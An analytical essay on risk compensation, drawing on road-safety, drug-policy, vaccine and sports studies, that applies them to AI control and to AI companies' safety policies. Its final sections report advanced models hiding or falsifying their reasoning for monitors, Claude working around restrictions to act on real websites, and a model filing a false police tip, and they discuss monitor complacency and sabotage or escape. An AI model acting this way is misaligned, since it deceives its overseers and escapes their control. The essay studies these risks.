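Peltzman later told an interviewer, in *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, that the study was "a primitive piece of work" and that he would ask an undergraduate who handed it in today to redo it. He still thought every regulation provokes some offsetting behaviour, and said his critics disputed the size of the response, not the theory. He also complained that people had mistakenly thought he opposed wearing seat belts.

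### Wilde's fixed target

In 1982 the psychologist Gerald Wilde went further than Peltzman, whose theory allows any amount of compensation. Wilde's theory of risk homeostasis, which researchers later tested on Munich taxi drivers, predicts full compensation because it treats a driver's preferred level of risk as a fixed target. Under this theory, a safer car cannot reduce deaths for long unless something also lowers the target.

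Most researchers reject the fixed target, partly because road deaths have fallen so much. Maheshri and Winston put the average fall in the American death rate at 3% a year from 1920 to 2010, which compounds to about 94%. A defender of Wilde could reply that people hold their yearly risk constant and drive many more miles than they did in 1920. But American deaths also fell relative to population between 1994 and the late 2010s, according to LibreTexts. People's targets may also have fallen as they have grown richer or more cautious, but if the target can move whenever deaths do, the theory no longer predicts much.

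Drivers also probably cannot aim for a precise level of risk, because they cannot observe it. Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026) reported 1.10 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in the United States in 2025. At that rate, someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would expect to be involved in one death about every 7,600 years, so no driver could learn from experience that the risk had fallen by a sixth. Drivers do notice skids and near misses, which may be why they respond to better grip or brakes, but skids and near misses are an unreliable guide to the chance of dying.

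The Munich taxi trial remains the best evidence for Wilde's theory, since antilock brakes did not reduce the drivers' crashes overall. But one case of full compensation does not show that compensation is always full, and studies of seat belts suggest it is not.

### Seat belt laws

In December 1984, New York passed the first American law requiring people to wear seat belts. Every state except New Hampshire had passed one by 1997, at different times and with different degrees of enforcement. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) used these differences to study traffic deaths in all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997.

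They had records of belt use in each state, mostly from observers posted at junctions, so they could estimate separately how a law affected belt use and how belt use affected deaths. Primary enforcement laws, which allowed police to stop a driver just for not wearing a belt, raised belt use by about 22 percentage points. Laws that allowed a fine only after a stop for some other offence raised it by about 11.

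People may be more likely to buckle up where driving is dangerous, so a simple comparison of deaths with belt use could make belts appear to cause deaths. Cohen and Einav therefore looked only at the changes in belt use that the laws had produced. They estimated that raising national use from 68% to 90% would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, or 4% to 8% of all road deaths. The federal government had predicted that it would save 5,536, or about 14%.

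Cohen and Einav tested for compensation by looking at deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, as Peltzman had. If belts made drivers careless, more of these people should have died as belt use rose. Some earlier studies had found that. Cohen and Einav could reproduce some of those findings with the earlier methods, but once they allowed for people buckling up in response to danger, they found no statistically significant effect of belt use on deaths outside the car.

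The test could have missed some compensation. About 5,000 people outside cars died each year, compared with 35,000 inside them, so a small increase in deaths outside cars would have been hard to detect. The test could also have missed riskier driving that endangers only the people in the car, such as taking a bend too fast on an empty road.

Belts still saved fewer lives than the government expected. If riskier driving explained the whole shortfall, it would have cancelled between 46% and 73% of the predicted benefit. Another possible explanation is that belt laws mainly changed the behaviour of people who were already fairly careful. Cohen and Einav cite evidence that cautious people are more likely to obey such laws. The drivers who ignored the law would then be the ones most likely to crash, so a rise in belt use would save fewer lives than expected even if nobody drove differently.

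Newer data support the main result. Anderson, Liang and Sabia, in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, reproduced Cohen and Einav's estimates, added 22 years of data and used a method designed for laws whose effects differ between states and change over time. They found that laws with primary enforcement reduced deaths inside vehicles by 5% to 9%, according to *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, FORRT's record of attempts to replicate Cohen and Einav's study.

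Maheshri and Winston make the gap between engineering and real life look wider than this, but they acknowledge that the studies they compare measure different things. Crash tests and crash reports suggest that belts reduce deaths by 40% to 60%, which is the benefit to a person who puts on a belt. Studies of whole states suggest about 10%, which seems to be how much deaths fall when more people wear belts.

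If a belt cuts the wearer's risk of death by 45% and nothing else changes, raising use from 68% to 90% multiplies deaths by (1 − 0.45 × 0.90)/(1 − 0.45 × 0.68), or about 0.86. That is a 14% fall, which matches the government's prediction but is larger than Cohen and Einav's 4% to 8%. Compensation and differences between drivers may both contribute to the gap.

### Airbags

The evidence of compensation is stronger for early airbags. Winston, Maheshri and the engineer Fred Mannering reported in 2006 that drivers' riskier behaviour seemed to offset the technical safety benefits of early airbags and antilock brakes. Maheshri and Winston cite this result, from their own earlier work, as behaviour consistent with Peltzman's theory. The result concerns the first generation of the equipment.

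Airbags also show why such studies are difficult. The United States did not require them in all new cars until 1998, so for some years buyers could choose whether to have them. People who bought cars with airbags were less likely than other drivers to be young or male, or to have been convicted of drink-driving. A simple comparison of the two groups would therefore make airbags look more effective than they were. To detect compensation, a researcher would first have to separate the effect of the airbag from the effect of these differences between drivers.

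Seat belts and airbags both protect people in a crash, so the difference between the two sets of findings is puzzling. Perhaps drivers who paid for an airbag feel more entitled to take extra risks than drivers whom a law forced to wear a seat belt. The studies also used different methods, which may explain the whole difference.

### Driver-assistance systems

*AI at the Wheel* (Maheshri, Winston and Wu, 2026) studied systems that automatically brake a car to avoid a collision or steer it back into its lane. It used records of every registered car and every accident in Texas over nine years. Manufacturers had added the systems to some versions of a model before others, so the researchers could compare cars that were otherwise nearly identical.

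Maheshri and colleagues found that the systems reduced a driver's risk of any accident by 11% to 14%, and the risk of a fatal single-vehicle accident by about a third. These figures include any effect of drivers becoming less careful, because the records covered cars that never crashed as well as those that did. Any compensation therefore offset only part of the systems' benefit. Its exact size is unknown because nobody knows how many accidents the systems would have prevented if people had driven as before.

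Insurance records support the same conclusion. Claims Journal's *HLDI* (2026) describes a Highway Loss Data Institute study of insurance claims for Mazda cars from 2015 to 2023. Automatic braking, lane-departure prevention and similar features reduced claims, and the benefit grew as Mazda combined and updated them. If drivers had steadily offset the extra safety by taking more risks, each addition should have reduced claims only a little.

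The results are worse for partial automation, which steers and controls speed continuously while the driver supervises. Researchers have documented drivers misusing it, and there is no convincing evidence that it prevents crashes in real use, so it is better understood as a convenience than a safety feature.

The difference is probably due to what each system leaves the driver to do. Emergency braking acts only at the last moment, so the driver still has to drive, whereas partial automation does the driving and leaves a person to watch for rare mistakes. Someone who has seen it take a thousand bends correctly has little reason to watch the next one as closely, and can spend the time on a phone call. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because accident and insurance records cannot show how attention changes as a driver gains experience.

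Companies that use AI control rely on both kinds of protection. An automatic monitor that blocks a dangerous action resembles emergency braking, because it works even if staff are not paying attention. Asking an employee to review everything an AI system does is closer to partial automation. If the system almost always behaves well, the reviewer may start approving its work without reading it. Suppose alert reviewers catch 90% of dangerous actions in a company's tests, but tired or trusting reviewers catch only 60% in actual use. Four times as many dangerous actions would then get through as the tests suggested, even if the company uses the system no more than before.

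### Naloxone

Naloxone is a drug that reverses opioid overdoses. Since about 2010, American states have passed laws that make it easier for ordinary people to get and use it. Some economists feared that these laws would encourage drug use by making it less deadly. They call this moral hazard. R Street Institute's *Reviewed Work* gives the example of drivers who take more risks in snow because their car has all-wheel drive.

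*The Effects of Naloxone Access Laws on Opioid Abuse, Mortality, and Crime* (Doleac and Mukherjee, 2022) compared states that passed naloxone access laws at different times. After a law passed, opioid-related emergency room visits and theft rose, with no measurable net reduction in deaths. An earlier version, *The Moral Hazard of Lifesaving Innovations* (2018), reported that the effects came mainly from cities and differed between regions. In the Midwest, opioid deaths rose by 14%. If the laws caused that rise, riskier behaviour more than offset the lives naloxone saved there.

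*With a Little Help from My Friends* reached a much more favourable conclusion from death records for 1999 to 2014. After adopting a naloxone law, states had 9% to 11% fewer opioid-related deaths than would otherwise have been expected.

The studies' results may differ partly because fentanyl, an opioid that can kill in tiny amounts, spread through the American drug supply in the mid-2010s and reached some regions earlier than others. A study that ends in 2014 covers little of this spread. If fentanyl reached a state around the time its naloxone law took effect, deaths could rise even though the law was saving lives. Doleac and Mukherjee suggested in 2018 that the laws might have increased fentanyl use. In that case the extra deaths would count as compensation, but it is hard to tell from dates alone whether a law increased fentanyl use or fentanyl happened to arrive at the same time.

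A law that allows people to carry naloxone does not supply it, and uptake was slow for years. Suppose a law brings naloxone to one overdose in ten, and the drug saves 80% of the people who would have died in those cases. The law would then prevent 8% of deaths, and a rise of about 9% in overdoses would cancel that benefit. But a study could easily miss an 8% fall when deaths are rising fast for other reasons, so finding no reduction is weak evidence that people took more drugs.

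Extra emergency visits do not prove that people used opioids more dangerously because naloxone was available. Someone whom naloxone revives may go to hospital instead of dying at home, and may overdose again the following month, so visits would rise even if every user took the same amount as before. A rise in theft is harder to explain this way, although people who survive may go on stealing to pay for drugs. To measure compensation, researchers would need to know whether people with access to naloxone used opioids more often or more dangerously, which state totals do not measure.

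The two sides are closer on policy than their results suggest. In their 2022 paper, Doleac and Mukherjee write that naloxone has a clear and important role in reducing harm but may not reduce deaths much unless governments also take other measures.

### HPV vaccination

Some parents and officials similarly worried that girls vaccinated against human papillomavirus (HPV), a sexually transmitted virus that can cause cancer, would feel safe and have riskier sex. Researchers could test this in Ontario because the province began offering the vaccine to girls in grade 8, aged about 13, in the 2007/08 school year.

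Girls who had finished grade 8 just before that were too old to qualify but differed little from those a year younger. Researchers at McGill and Queen's universities compared girls on either side of the cutoff, a method called regression discontinuity. McGill Reporter's *HPV vaccine does not appear to increase risky sexual behaviour* describes their study of 260,493 girls, of whom 128,712 were eligible. The researchers followed the girls to the end of grade 12 and counted pregnancies and sexually transmitted infections other than HPV. The vaccine prevents neither, so an increase would have been a sign of riskier sex.

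About 6% of the girls had at least one of these outcomes. Being eligible for the programme made almost no difference to that risk (relative risk 0.99, 95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.06). For girls who received the vaccine because of the programme, the relative risk was 0.96 (0.81 to 1.14). At the top of that range, the vaccine would have led to one of these outcomes in fewer than 1 girl in 100.

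This evidence is more convincing than most of the road studies because eligibility depended on an age cutoff and the groups were very large. It does not rule out changes in behaviour that led to neither pregnancy nor infection. Fear of HPV also probably had little effect on the girls' behaviour before the vaccine. Pregnancy is a more immediate worry for most teenagers than a cancer that might appear decades later, and the vaccine did not reduce the risk of pregnancy.

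### When people use up the extra safety

The table sets these results beside those for antilock brakes and PrEP.

| Measure | Change in behaviour | Net effect |
|---|---|---|
| American vehicle standards | Large in Peltzman's study, small or absent in later ones | Fewer deaths, according to most later studies |
| Seat belt laws | No significant rise in deaths outside the car | 5% to 9% fewer deaths inside it, with primary enforcement |
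| Early airbags | Riskier driving | Benefit apparently offset |
| Antilock brakes | Less attentive driving in the Munich trial | Little change in fatal crashes |
| Automatic braking and similar systems | Unknown | 11% to 14% lower accident risk |
| Partial automation | Documented misuse | No convincing evidence of fewer crashes |
| Naloxone access laws | Disputed | No measurable change in deaths, or 9% to 11% fewer |
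| PrEP | Probably some riskier sex | 86% fewer HIV infections in the PROUD trial |
| HPV vaccination | None detected | No sign that behaviour reduced the benefit |

Compensation is largest where people can easily turn extra safety into something they want. Psychologists call driving a self-paced task because drivers decide how hard to make it. Science Serving Society, a website on traffic safety, contrasts ordinary drivers with those who drove buses and streetcars in Helsinki between 1947 and 1973. Among the Helsinki drivers, those who did better on skill tests had fewer crashes. They had to keep to a timetable, so they could not use their skill to go faster, and it made them safer. An ordinary driver with the same skill might use it to overtake more often.

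Antilock brakes and partial automation give drivers an immediate benefit, such as being able to brake later or look at a phone. The HPV vaccine gives a girl no new reason to have riskier sex unless fear of HPV had been stopping her. Seat belts fall in between because they make crashes less deadly but don't make the car handle better at speed.

Weaker protections also take less extra risk-taking to cancel, as the break-even formula implies. A modest change in behaviour could cancel the small benefit of antilock brakes, but not the much larger benefit of PrEP. This helps to explain why the clearest cases of full compensation involve weak safeguards.

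An AI company is more like an ordinary driver than a Helsinki bus driver, who has to keep to a timetable. The company chooses its own pace and can turn added safety into faster research or more sales. The limits on capability and research that Trammell and Gan modelled would restrict the company much as the timetable restricts the bus driver.

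## Motor racing and contact sports

A racing driver has a more immediate use for extra safety than an ordinary driver, because overtaking one car on the last lap can win a race rather than save a few seconds on the way to work. Racing drivers constantly decide whether to go for a gap, and their decision depends partly on how badly a crash would hurt them.

Suppose a driver gains 10 units from a successful pass and loses 90 from a crash, 30 for the wrecked car and lost race and 60 for the average injury. Trying the pass is worthwhile if the chance of crashing is below 10%. If new equipment cuts the injury loss to 20, a crash loses the driver 50, and the driver should accept a chance of up to about 17%. Crashes become more frequent but less harmful. Total harm from injuries rises only if a great many possible passes carry a crash risk between 10% and 17%. The equipment doesn't reduce the loss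 from a wrecked car and a lost race, which restrains the driver even when injury is unlikely.

### Stock-car racing

Racing in NASCAR, the main American stock-car series, avoids many of the problems that make road accidents hard to study. According to Building Speed's *NASCAR Drivers’ Risky Behavior and the Peltzman Effect* (2015), the cars are similar, the safety equipment is compulsory, the drivers are all highly skilled and they rarely race in the wet.

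Sobel and Nesbit (2007), in *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly*, used race and accident records from 1972 to 1993 and measured reckless driving by accidents. They found that making cars 10% safer led to about 2% more reckless driving. Accidents rose but injuries fell, so compensation was partial. If safer cars cut the chance of injury in each crash by 10% and more reckless driving raises the number of crashes by 2%, injuries fall by 8.2% (0.9 × 1.02 = 0.918), and drivers give up less than a fifth of the safety gain.

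Sobel and Nesbit also looked separately at five drivers with long careers, including Richard Petty, to check that newcomers and occasional entrants had not produced the result. These five had more accidents as the cars became safer, though they were also getting older.

Sobel called the outcome "a win-win situation" in Insurance Journal's *Auto Safety Backfires at NASCAR, Says Professor* (2007), because fans enjoy crashes and fewer drivers get hurt. But Pope and Tollison (2010) found in *Rubbin' Is Racin'* that a major safety rule on the HANS device, which restrains a driver's head and neck in a crash, led to more accidents on the track and more risk to spectators and pit crews. The device protects only the driver, so a mechanic in the pits faces the extra danger without the protection. Ross (2009) explains in *More Peltzman Effects in NASCAR* that Sobel and Nesbit's data ended before NASCAR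 introduced the device.

NASCAR made head and neck restraints mandatory after Dale Earnhardt died in a crash at the 2001 Daytona 500. It also installed energy-absorbing barriers and tightened its rules on seats and belts. Because these changes came close together, it is hard to attribute extra accidents to any one of them. Chong and Restrepo (2017), in *Regulatory Protective Measures and Risky Behavior*, object that both NASCAR studies use imperfect measures of risk-taking and cannot separate drivers' responses from other trends in racing accidents.

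The drivers seem to have been much safer overall, whatever caused the extra crashes. ABC News' *Crashing Lessons From NASCAR* reported that accidents were more common than five years earlier, but that injuries had fallen over that time and nobody had died in competition, despite 3,000 crashes.

A later study by Andrew Maness covered 662 races from 1994 to 2013. According to the blog Sex, Drugs and Economics (2014), it found that a 10% improvement in safety increased recklessness by as much as 3.8%, nearly twice Sobel and Nesbit's figure. The HANS device, the new barriers and a safer car design called the Car of Tomorrow together increased the number of wrecked vehicles by 3.6%. The extra wrecks would have cancelled the benefit only if the three measures had made each wreck less than 3.5% safer for the driver, which is hard to believe given the record after 2001. When the Car of Tomorrow debuted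 in March 2007, Nesbit predicted in Jayski's *Study* (2007) that accidents would rise while teams learned to handle the car and then settle at a higher rate than before.

Formula One provides stronger evidence of full compensation. In *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation*, Potter (2011) estimated that safety changes between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average. The estimated driver response was larger when he looked only at changes in the chance that an accident would be fatal. That fits the overtaking example, in which drivers take more chances because a crash will hurt them less. But the estimate covers only eleven seasons of one sport, so it is weak evidence that compensation was exactly full.

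### When officials relax the rules

NASCAR's officials also responded to the safety improvements. In January 2010 they announced they would drop the restrictions on bump-drafting at the fastest tracks. In bump-drafting, a driver pushes the car in front so that both go faster, and a badly judged push can cause a crash. NASCAR had restricted it after Earnhardt's death. NASCAR also decided to give the cars more horsepower at some races. A spokesman told ABC News' *The New NASCAR* (2010) that drivers could now be more aggressive, and that this was "a result of the safety efforts we've implemented over the last few years".

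NASCAR had a commercial reason to allow more risk, because attendance and television audiences had been falling and it hoped more exciting races would bring fans back. The safety improvements made the added risk easier to justify. Dai expects something similar from AI companies. The rule change came during the period Maness studied, so it may have caused some of the extra wrecks he found.

Some people in the sport thought drivers had forgotten the danger. In 2006, after other drivers had wrecked his team's cars three times that season, Roush Racing's president, Geoff Smith, complained of an "undeserved complacency", according to Econlib. Building Speed found that only eight of the more than 40 full-time drivers in 2015 had raced when crashes were still killing people in NASCAR's top series. If drivers learn caution from seeing colleagues die, less cautious drivers will gradually replace cautious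 ones during a long safe period, though nobody has tested whether the older NASCAR drivers were more careful. Kulveit makes a similar argument about AI accidents.

### Face protection in ice hockey

Ice hockey provides better evidence on individual behaviour. From 2001 to 2006, players in the National Hockey League (NHL) could choose whether to wear a visor, a clear shield that protects the eyes and face. Chong and Restrepo compared how these players behaved in the NHL and in European, minor and junior leagues that required visors. Of the 833 players, 268 chose to wear a visor in the NHL and 565 wore one only where they had to.

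Chong and Restrepo measured aggression by penalty minutes, the time players must spend off the ice for fouls such as tripping, elbowing and charging.

| Players | Penalty minutes per game in the NHL | Penalty minutes per game where visors were compulsory | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always wore a visor | 0.64 | 1.16 | 0.52 |
| Wore one only when required | 0.93 | 1.60 | 0.67 |

Both groups received more penalties outside the NHL, perhaps because referees there were stricter, but the increase was 0.15 minutes larger for players who had to put on a visor. After adjusting for differences between players, leagues and seasons, Chong and Restrepo estimated that a compulsory visor added 0.19 penalty minutes a game, about a sixth of the average of 1.14.

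A second test came when a labour dispute cancelled the NHL's 2004 season and many players moved temporarily to leagues that required visors. Among 236 of these players, compulsory visors added an estimated 0.44 penalty minutes a game for those who normally played without one, more than half the sample average. The difference in penalty minutes between them and the players who normally wore visors had been small before the dispute, and it largely disappeared when they returned to the NHL.

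The second estimate is less precise than it looks because it relies on only a few leagues and seasons. A test designed for small samples gave a p-value of 0.06, just short of the usual standard for significance. The two estimates fell to 0.10 and 0.36 after allowing for the possibility that aggressive players draw more penalties in some leagues. Poor vision may also have caused some clumsy fouls, since visors can fog up or get dirty and players scored slightly fewer goals while wearing them. Even so, the pattern appeared in almost every league that required visors, which makes it some of the clearest evidence that protective equipment can make competitors more aggressive.

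### Injuries to wearers and to opponents

Penalty minutes don't show whether players were better or worse protected overall. *Peltzman on Ice* (Chong and Restrepo, 2011), an earlier version of the study, described the added aggression as "partially offsetting" the visor's benefit, and injury studies support that view. One study of elite amateur players, cited in *Head, Neck, and Shoulder Injuries in Ice Hockey*, found 158.9 injuries per 1,000 hours of play among those with no face protection. The rate was 73.5 with half shields and 23.2 with full shields, the latter 85% lower than with no protection. These figures already include the effect of any extra aggression by the players who wore shields.

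Players who choose protection may differ from those who don't. The American Academy of Ophthalmology's *Research shows visor usage leads to four-fold reduction in injuries* describes a study in which NHL players without visors had 4.23 times the risk of eye injury. They also played more aggressively, which may explain part of the gap. This difference in style could easily hide risk compensation, because someone comparing the two groups might conclude that visors calm players down, even though the same players seem to play more aggressively when made to wear one.

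Pucks caused 37% of the eye injuries, high sticks 28%, and fights and scrums 18%, so a player who becomes more aggressive can cancel only a limited part of the visor's protection. The NHL began requiring visors for new players in 2013, and the American Academy of Ophthalmology reports that eye injuries in the league fell significantly between 2010 and 2018. Without a comparison league, it is hard to say how much of the fall the rule caused.

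If visors lead to rougher play, the harm should be clearest in injuries they don't prevent, such as concussions. *The Effect of Face Shields on Head and Neck Injuries* (2000) discusses a study by Benson and colleagues in which full shields reduced facial and dental injuries compared with half shields, without increasing concussions or neck injuries. *The Effect of Visors on Head and Facial Injury* (2006) found no significant effect of visors on concussions in the NHL's 2001–02 season. A review of youth hockey, *Research Progress on Common Sports Injuries Among Youth Ice Hockey Players*, concludes that full face protection may make concussions less severe.

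These comparisons could miss harm to opponents. If a player in a visor charges harder and concusses someone on the other team, the injury is counted under the victim's equipment. To detect this harm, researchers would have to record what the player who caused each injury was wearing. The evidence that protection helps the wearer is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it does no harm to others.

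Officials and coaches in other sports have similar worries. Some coaches speak of a "gladiator effect", in which headgear makes players feel invincible. Chong and Restrepo quote the chairman of the National Football League's Competition Committee, who thought better helmets had made American football players more willing to launch themselves headfirst at opponents. This is an opinion, but the danger he describes is greater with hard helmets than with visors, because a hard helmet can make a headfirst tackle more effective as well as less painful. Players might therefore tackle this way even if they felt no safer.

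### How AI development compares with sport

AI companies, like racing drivers, gain from being ahead of their rivals, which makes risk compensation more likely. The size of the reward may also matter. In *The Incentive Effects of Tournament Compensation Systems*, Becker and Huselid (1992) studied 28 NASCAR races from 1990. They compared the average prize for the top 20 finishers with the average for everyone else. As a sign of accidents, they used caution laps, which drivers complete slowly while crews clear debris from the track.

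Larger prize gaps did not lead to more caution laps over most of the range of gaps. But when the gap was already very large, another $1,000 raised the number of caution laps by more than 10%. That finding relies on at most three races with unusually large gaps, and it became much weaker when Becker and Huselid included the Daytona 500. It suggests that extreme rewards might encourage recklessness where ordinary ones don't, but it is far too little evidence to predict how companies would behave in a race for superintelligence.

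*No guts, no glory* (Eriksen and Kvaløy, 2015) gives clearer evidence that competition can make people take risks that don't help them win. In its experimental contests, the best strategy was to take no risk. In the most competitive version, fewer than 10% of participants chose that strategy in the first rounds, and most of the others took more risk as the game went on. People took less risk when there were fewer contestants or when they could not see what the winners had done. AI companies watch each other's releases closely, so a reckless release that succeeds could encourage others.

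A racing driver's equipment also protects the person who decides how fast to go, whereas AI control would mainly protect people outside the AI company. This makes compensation less likely, since a company that ignores harm to outsiders has no reason to change its plans when those outsiders become safer. But if a safeguard also lowers the company's own risk enough to bring it into the dangerous valley, outsiders could be in more danger than before, like the spectators and pit crews in Pope and Tollison's study.

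Accidents in motor racing are frequent enough to learn from. NASCAR drivers had about 600 crashes a year in the early 2000s and could see that colleagues were walking away unhurt. AI companies have no such record of catastrophes, so their staff can't gradually learn from experience how much extra risk a safeguard lets them take. That makes habitual compensation less likely, but it also makes mistakes harder to correct. If more drivers had been injured under NASCAR's looser rules, officials would probably have noticed within a season or two, but a company that trusted a weak safeguard too much might see nothing wrong until a disaster.

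Sports also have referees. NASCAR officials can send a reckless driver to the pits or out of the race, which reduces the advantage of driving dangerously. This protection can be limited even in ice hockey, where referees watch a small rink with the players in full view. *Acute injuries in male elite ice hockey players* found that about half of concussions came from checks to the head or from behind, and that referees called a penalty in only 32% of these cases. AI companies do much of their riskiest work internally, and no American regulator has a general power to stop them, so they have more freedom than athletes to turn a safety gain into speed. NASCAR relaxed its rules in 2010 after safeguards improved, and a regulator with the power to stop AI companies would have to resist pressure to do the same.

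## What AI companies and users did as safeguards improved

AI companies mostly write their own rules, whereas NASCAR drivers could race more aggressively only after officials relaxed the sport's rules. The companies' safety policies set out in advance when they will release a dangerous model and how safeguards affect that decision. It is harder to tell whether better safeguards caused the companies' later actions.

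### Whether safety is holding companies back

Risk compensation can occur only if safety concerns are limiting what companies deploy. In November 2026, people familiar with Anthropic and OpenAI told Mills that both companies had struggled to make their strongest models safe enough to release. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

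These accounts suggest that safety concerns were holding the companies back, but the sources are anonymous employees and companies that want to appear careful. Neither company named the models it was holding back or said when it would otherwise have released them. Some employees also feared that executives would choose profits over safety, in which case the companies might stop holding models back.

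The restraint applies mainly to public release. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped produce proofs for hundreds of mathematics problems. But AI control largely addresses sabotage and escape, which can happen without public release. Mills reports that unreleased models caused some of the industry's most shocking safety incidents, and Anthropic's spokesperson agreed that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

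Better monitoring could therefore increase exposure without changing any release dates, if it made staff willing to run more copies of a model internally or give them more freedom. Outsiders could detect this only if companies disclosed how much they use each unreleased model, what they allow it to do, and when and why those permissions changed.

Sources also told Mills that researchers had found no technical way to control the most advanced models. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, and others wanted companies to stop training new models. The most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. A safeguard that relies on reading a model's reasoning would work less well on such models, and a company that didn't account for this would take more risk than it intended.

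In October 2026, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations after Claude took unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* reports that in most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic suspended access even though it described the impact of these actions as minimal.

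This is risk compensation in reverse: Anthropic learned that its protection was weaker than it had thought, and it reduced exposure. But suspending internet access during tests is a much smaller sacrifice than withholding a product, so the episode is weak evidence of how Anthropic would treat a valuable release. The reaction also depended on staff noticing the problem. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 had submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website, and Anthropic took about two months to detect and report it.

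Anthropic's next steps would be better evidence. If it adds safeguards and restores the access its models had before, risk should be lower than it was in the summer. If it gives them more access than before, the new safeguards may have led to some compensation. Anthropic could settle this by publishing the date of each change and the reasons staff gave at the time.

### Rules that allow release once safeguards are good enough

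Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the policy defined levels of AI capability and the safeguards each required, and Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Under such a rule, a company that finishes its safeguards sooner can release its model sooner.

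Releasing a model earlier need not be harmful if the company's release rule sets the right limit on risk. Suppose a company will release a model only if the chance that it causes a catastrophe is at most 0.1%. The company's next model would have a 2% chance without safeguards, so it needs safeguards that remove 95% of the risk. If researchers finish them in June instead of December, people get the model six months earlier, but the chance of catastrophe is still 0.1%. A later model with a 4% chance without safeguards would need ones that remove 97.5% of the risk. Better safeguards let the company release models that would be more dangerous without them, as under Gan's risk ceiling, but the rule still limits the risk from each one to 0.1%.

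That risk is still higher than if the company had not used the model, and it adds up to about 2% over twenty releases. Whether the risk is worth taking depends on how much good the models do and whether they replace something more dangerous. The rule also fails if the company overrates its safeguards. If the safeguards removed only 80% of the danger, the first model's risk would be 0.4%, four times the limit.

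Anthropic applied such a rule when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It added stronger security against theft and new restrictions on help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It described these safeguards as precautionary because it had not determined whether the model had definitively crossed the threshold that required them. Without them, Anthropic would have had to show that the model was below the threshold or delay the release, so having them ready probably made the release easier. But Anthropic might otherwise have decided that the model was below the threshold and released it on the same day without them, in which case the safeguards only reduced risk. Knowing what release date Anthropic had planned before it finished the safeguards would help show which explanation is right.

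Eight days before that launch, Anthropic had also narrowed the security standard. According to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the standard no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state. The company reasoned that only a few employees could steal a model, and that the main danger of weapons misuse came from large numbers of people using a model without its safeguards. That reasoning may be correct, but the change shows that a company can meet its own requirement by changing it as well as by improving its safeguards.

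METR (2026), an independent group that evaluates AI systems, reviewed what Anthropic's February 2026 risk report said about the automation of AI research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. For example, METR thought a survey about the use of Anthropic's models provided little evidence about overall risk because of its sample size and the way it framed questions.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered the August report. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A company that is late to recognise that it has crossed a threshold will also be late to apply the matching safeguards, even if it follows all its own rules.

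### What the policies allow when rivals are less careful

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. One executive said that making such commitments alone made little sense while competitors pressed ahead.

On 2 December, Anthropic still listed the July 2026 version of its policy as current. That version separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. One recommendation covers AI systems that have extensive access to sensitive assets and could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic thinks a developer should make a strong argument that its systems will not do this. The argument might include evidence that the developer monitors the systems and restricts what they can do internally.

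Control research could therefore help a company argue for going ahead. But for its own part, Anthropic plans to address this danger only by reporting on its models, its monitoring and the overall level of risk. Anthropic expects to meet the wider recommendation but does not guarantee that it will.

Anthropic promises to delay in some situations involving "highly capable" models, which it defines as those that cross its threshold for automating AI research.

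| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make a strong argument of this kind | Delay as needed until its own protection is at least as good as theirs |
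| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could add at a similar or lower cost | Try hard to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The table does not cover a close race against a rival with weak safeguards. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too, but it does not promise to. If it thinks the industry is already imposing a high level of risk, it can partly justify going ahead by arguing that its own systems add little to that risk. It must then explain how it compares with its competitors. If this argument plays a major role, Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the risk report.

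A hypothetical example shows why this argument is tempting. Suppose two rivals each create an independent 5% chance of catastrophe, for a total of 9.75%. If a third company adds an independent 3% chance, the total rises to about 12.5%. If it waits for safeguards that reduce its own risk to 1%, the total is about 10.7%. By waiting, the company may lose its place in the race while reducing the total by less than two percentage points. But if all three companies waited until they reached 1%, the total would be about 3%.

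Other companies have made similar allowances. Under its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI could reduce the safeguards it required if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable ones. OpenAI would have to announce the reduction, judge that the reduction did not meaningfully increase overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind wrote in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

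If a company relaxes a rule because of its rivals, that is not risk compensation, because no safeguard caused the change. Such a company is probably not waiting for better safeguards. Control is more likely to lead to earlier deployment at a company that has a clear lead and has promised to wait for a strong safety argument.

Competition can also lead companies to adopt more safeguards. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, describes asking new hires to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them. He writes that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and thinks it works best when the company setting the example is in the lead, but he acknowledges that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

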